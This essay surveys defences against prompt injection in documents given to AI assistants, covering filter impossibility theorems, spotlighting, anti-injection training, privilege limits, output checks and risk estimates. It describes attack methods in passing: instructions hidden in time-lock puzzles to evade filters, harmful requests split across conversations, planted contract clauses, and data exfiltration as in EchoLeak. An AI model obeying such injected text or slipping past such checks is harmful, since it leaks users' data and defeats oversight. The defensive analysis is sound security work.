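The checker is weaker than the chat model mainly because of cost. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) add in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a checker as capable as the chat model could replace it, and the operator would then need a way to keep the checker itself safe. An operator can pay for a checker as strong as the chat model, but an injection can mislead that checker too.

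The same words can be harmless or malicious depending on context. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars, which is normal from a user but may be an attack in a document. A gate that knows where the text came from can handle that case. It has more trouble with planted text that reads like the rest of the document, such as a false clause in a contract. According to *PARSE* (2026), Meta's harm classifier Llama Guard 4 reacts strongly to openly unsafe content but can't detect text that imitates legitimate professional writing.

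In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns that an attack can be worded in unlimited ways, which is a problem for any list of banned phrases. Trained classifiers also recognise wordings similar to those they have learned, but only up to a point. *AgentShield* (2026) tested two injection detectors on 284 attacks and 177 harmless prompts in several languages. Both did badly outside English, and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed almost every attack.

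The three premises are plausible, but they imply only that some bad files will get through. An operator can't use them to estimate how many people will upload such a file or how hard it is to write one.

### What the theorems prove

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes parts of this argument mathematically precise, starting with files that contain programs. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way, unless all programs do or none do. A filter that tries to block harmful programs and allow harmless ones will therefore get some wrong.

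Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real computers. The theorem also doesn't prevent operators from blocking every harmful program by refusing all program code. That would be fine for an office that uploads contracts, but not for a software firm.

Their second theorem concerns the model's answers and applies even to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden if the user can decode it. For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. The filter can't determine whether the user has the key, so it would have to forbid the permitted text as well. This means that a consistent filter must allow either all texts or none.

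The proof works, but its standard is extreme because a harmless summary counts as forbidden if its words might mean something else in a secret code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models don't always apply such codes correctly and that the theorem does not cover filters that examine the question and answer together. The theorem also assumes that the user is the attacker, but the manager with the doctored contract has no secret code.

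Glukhov and colleagues also describe users who request harmless pieces in separate conversations and then combine them into something harmful. A check that examines each file or answer separately can't detect this, but the user must already know how the pieces fit together.

Ball and colleagues examine the check in front of the model. Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation that extra machines can't speed up. A well-known version requires calculating

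r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large secret primes and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but everyone else has to do t squarings one after another. In the proof, the attacker locks an instruction in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve it and follows the instruction, while a much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

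The theorem shows that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is some model that cannot be protected by any filter that runs much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues designed that model to find and obey hidden puzzles. They accept that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that artificial-looking weaknesses have become real before, as when thieves took more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. This is a reasonable warning, but it does not show that any commercial model has this weakness.

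The result also holds only if the puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe and the filter can't examine the model's internals. It therefore doesn't rule out probes or slower judges. Ball and colleagues extend it to slower filters, but only if the model shares a secret with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker can use. They also extend it to filters that rewrite prompts, if there are watermarks that survive the rewriting.

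Ball and colleagues show that a model could produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. They point out that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Software can easily detect an email to an unknown address, but detecting their example, a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers, is much harder.

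In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested filters on several current models. More filtering effort reduced the rate of harmful answers, but the rate levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. They measured harm by looking for keywords, which can also appear in harmless answers, so part of the remaining rate may be measurement error.

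### What a gate still achieves

A check can be useful even if some harmful files get past it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that machine-learning filters can make attacks harder, and many real attempts are simple, like those in the résumé study.

Zhang and colleagues also compared three filters on the attacks they had used to test page images as a defence. They counted an attack as successful if any of three versions worked. DataFilter, which rewrites documents to remove injections, reduced the success rate on GPT-5.4 from 87.5% to 12.5%, but the share of useful answers fell from 99% to 87%. DataSentinel, which blocks suspicious text, reduced the success rate only to 69.6%. PromptLocate, which tries to delete just the injected passage, barely changed it.

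Blocking can also stop the assistant from finishing its work. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested Prompt Guard 2 with Google's Gemma-4-12B model on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks. The detector reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.5% to 16.1%. But the share of tasks the assistant completed while under attack also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%, probably because the detector blocked information the assistant needed.

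*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) tested assistants that answer questions from web pages and found that attacks succeeded least often when every defence was used together, with little loss of usefulness. Attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more often in every configuration, but the full combination still worked best. Screening can therefore be worthwhile even if a determined person can get past it.

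Operators can't assume that the model will ignore injected instructions that the check misses. In *INFUSE* (2026), injections succeeded in 19.6% of attack runs on average. They succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5, 12.6% against GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano, so a newer or more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

In his post for the NCSC, David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, because models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to be wary of any product that claims to stop them. He considers ordinary software rules that limit what the system can do more important than keeping malicious text away from the model.

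### Marking document text as untrusted

Spotlighting marks document text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft described three versions. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the document. Datamarking replaces every space in the document with a special character. Encoding rewrites the whole document in another format, usually base-64, which represents data using 64 basic characters. In each version, the operator explains the marking to the model and tells it not to obey anything in the marked text.

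Microsoft's Foundry platform offers the base-64 version as a preview feature that is off by default. Microsoft says it works only for models used through the Chat Completions API, one of the interfaces for sending requests to a model. The feature has no separate charge, but the encoded document uses more tokens and may exceed the model's input limit.

Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so the 600,000-character contract grows to 800,000. The number of tokens can rise by more than a third, because encoded text isn't made of ordinary words. If a token covered only two encoded characters, the contract would need 400,000 tokens instead of about 150,000. A model with a limit of 200,000 tokens could then read the original but not the encoded copy. Text in languages such as Russian grows even more, because each Cyrillic letter usually takes two bytes.

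The model must also decode the text correctly. Hines and colleagues found that GPT-4 handled base-64 well, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse on its tasks and sometimes made mistakes or invented content. Operators should test whether their model reports fees and dates correctly from encoded contracts. Microsoft warns that the model may also mention the encoding in its answer, which would confuse a manager who never asked about it. Operators who build this feature themselves should run the injection detector before encoding the text, since a detector trained on ordinary language is unlikely to recognize injections in base-64.

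Hines and colleagues got impressive results in the original test, which used 1,000 synthetic documents containing simple instructions to return a single keyword. The table compares their results for GPT-3.5 Turbo with Dhouib and colleagues' results for two recent open models on AgentDojo.

| Marking | Model | Attacks that succeeded without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | GPT-3.5 Turbo | About 60% | About 30% |
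| Datamarking | GPT-3.5 Turbo | About 50% | 3.1% |
| Base-64 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Over 50% | 0.0% |
| Delimiting | Gemma-4-12B | 39.5% | 43.9% |
| Delimiting | Nemotron-3-Nano | 11.7% | 11.4% |

The newer tests used more varied attacks, and delimiting made almost no difference to their success rate or slightly increased it. Delimiting also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemma completed from 84.5% to 80.4%. *AgentShield* likewise found that delimiting didn't help or made things worse for three of four models. Neither team tested base-64, so these results don't show that it fails. Hines and colleagues had already advised against delimiting, partly because attackers who learn the symbols can imitate them. An operator still shouldn't expect the near-zero attack success rates from 2024 on a current model without testing it.

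Google tried a related method in Gemini, inserting a special token every eight characters in emails. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this worked mainly by breaking up the injection's words, which made the model less likely to treat them as instructions. The method may therefore depend little on the model identifying the text as untrusted, and the researchers expected it to be weak in some languages.

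A mark also can't force the model to behave differently. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that for any reversible marking, some possible model reacts to the marked text exactly as another model reacts to the original. Encoding a document preserves any injected instructions, so the protection depends on how the model reacts to the mark. *PARSE* adds that marking gives no useful signal when planted text imitates the document's own content. If the supplier inserts a false fee, the model will correctly treat it as document text and report it.

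Delimiters add little overhead, so they are worth using anyway if tests show that they do no harm. Base-64 encoding works better for short documents read by capable models than for 200-page contracts.

### Training the model to ignore injections

A model's developer can train it to follow the user's request even when a document contains other instructions. One such method, SecAlign++, teaches the model to prefer answers to the user's task over answers that obey the document's instructions. On the AgentDojo test, it reduced the share of attacks on Gemma that succeeded from 39.5% to 1.1%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 84.5% to 77.3%. On another test, AgentDyn, task completion fell from 61.7% to 45.6%.

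Dhouib and colleagues found that training can make a model too reluctant to use guidance in its data. In one example, a user asked the assistant to change a password without further help. The original model retrieved the verification code and finished the task, while the trained model stopped and asked the user for the code.

Their own method, RAISED, tries to keep the model's normal behaviour. The original model creates practice tasks, solves them and writes injections for them. A copy then trains on the same tasks with and without the injections, and learns to make the same predictions that the original made without them. For each token, training minimises

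D(q ‖ p)

where q is the original model's prediction from the clean text, p is the copy's prediction, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. D is zero when the predictions match.

With RAISED, Gemma followed 1.0% of the attacks and still completed 83.5% of ordinary tasks. Qwen3.8-27B followed 0.9% of the attacks, down from 5.8%. These results are strong, but the attacks did not adapt to the trained model. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so an operator using a commercial model has to rely on the provider's training and test how well it works.

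### Limiting tools, data and actions

The consequences of a miss depend heavily on what the assistant can access. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw that has since been fixed, let an outsider without any account privileges make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose information over a network, according to its official record in GCVE (2025), a public register of software flaws.

David C recommends a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a supplier has no right to read a manager's mailbox, so the manager's assistant shouldn't be able to read it while the supplier's contract is open. Ordinary program code should enforce this, because an instruction to the model could fail in the same way as the model's other defences.

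The restriction has to last as long as any of the contract's text, or the model's summary of it, remains in the conversation. It should also cover private material that the assistant has already loaded. If the manager's emails are in the conversation when she uploads the contract, blocking access to her mailbox doesn't remove them, so the application should start a new conversation for the contract.

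This prevents leaks and unauthorised actions even when an injection fully controls the model. It also makes the assistant less convenient, because the manager can no longer ask it to compare the contract with last year's emails and write to the supplier in one step. The application can restore some of this convenience by having one model without tools extract the fee, dates and notice period into a fixed form, which another model with access to email can use without reading the contract. If the form accepts only numbers and dates, it can't contain an instruction, though the values may still be false.

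CaMeL, a related system that Dhouib and colleagues describe, works out the sequence of steps from the user's request and enforces permissions outside the model, so text in a document can't add a new step. This suits predictable tasks, but works less well when the user asks the assistant to follow a document's instructions, because the steps are unknown until the assistant reads the document.

If the assistant must act while an untrusted file is open, the application can ask the user first. If the action is an email, the user should see the recipient and full text exactly as the software will send them, because a hijacked model could describe the email misleadingly. Confirmation can stop an obviously wrong payment or message, but people who approve 30 routine actions a day will probably stop reading them. The application should therefore ask only before actions that send data out, spend money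 or can't easily be reversed. Confirmation also doesn't correct a false summary.

### Checking the output

An output check examines the model's answer or proposed action before it takes effect. It can catch harmful content that the input check couldn't predict from the upload, such as a more persuasive version of a violent tract. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter has more information than an input filter because it can examine both the prompt and the answer.

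Simple rules work well for controlling the model's actions. The application can reject an email to an address the user didn't supply, or block links and images that point to unknown servers, because these could carry private data out of the conversation. For a contract summary, it can compare every fee and date with the text extracted from the document. This catches numbers the model invented, but not false numbers already in the extracted text.

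Omissions are harder to detect, because a summary that leaves out the termination fee may still be correct in everything it includes. The application can require every contract summary to cover renewal, termination and liability, with a page reference for each. If the summary lacks one of these, the manager knows to look for it in the contract herself. A checklist works for contracts but would be of little use for unfamiliar types of document.

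Output checks add their own false alarms, and they add delay because the application has to hold back the answer until the check finishes.

Monitoring can reveal attacks that every other check missed. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious behaviour, possibly including the model's full inputs and outputs and its use of tools. Attackers often need several attempts, so repeated failed tool calls may give an early warning. *AgentShield*, which uses deception to detect compromised agents, reached a detection rate of 71.9% in 160 runs on GPT-4o mini when combined with delimiting. Logs don't undo an email the assistant has already sent. They may also contain confidential contracts, so the operator has to restrict who can read them and delete them on time.

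### How much to rely on the gate

Suppose two assistants each receive 10,000 contracts, 100 of which contain an injection. One can only summarise the uploaded contract. The other can also read the manager's mail and send messages. If each model follows one in five of the injections that get past the gate, the expected loss is:

100 × (1 − recall) × 0.2 × cost of a successful injection

The one-in-five rate is close to the *INFUSE* average. We assume a successful injection costs €500 in the summariser, where it can distort a decision, and €50,000 in the mail assistant, where it can expose years of correspondence.

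| Gate's recall | Successful injections | Loss, summariser | Loss, mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 20 | €10,000 | €1,000,000 |
| 90% | 2 | €1,000 | €100,000 |
| 99% | 0.2 | €100 | €10,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | €10 | €1,000 |

With a check that catches 90% of attacks, the summariser's expected loss is €1,000. The mail assistant's check would have to catch 99.9% to match that. No operator should count on that rate, since detectors often do much worse on unfamiliar attacks than in their published tests. Withholding the mail tools while a contract is open would reduce the mail assistant's expected loss to €1,000 with the same 90% check.

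The summariser can therefore rely heavily on the check that screens its documents. It has no tools to withhold, so the other protection comes mainly from the model's training, marking the document's text as untrusted, and checking the summary. A summariser that also opens links or loads images from the web can send data out, so it doesn't belong in this category.

The mail assistant benefits more from a good gate, because each injection it stops would have done more harm, but it should depend on the gate less. Its designers should assume that an injection will eventually get through, and set the permissions so that the firm could withstand the damage. Some products can't work under such limits, for example an assistant meant to read strangers' emails and act on them without supervision. David C concludes that if the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the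 wrong tool.
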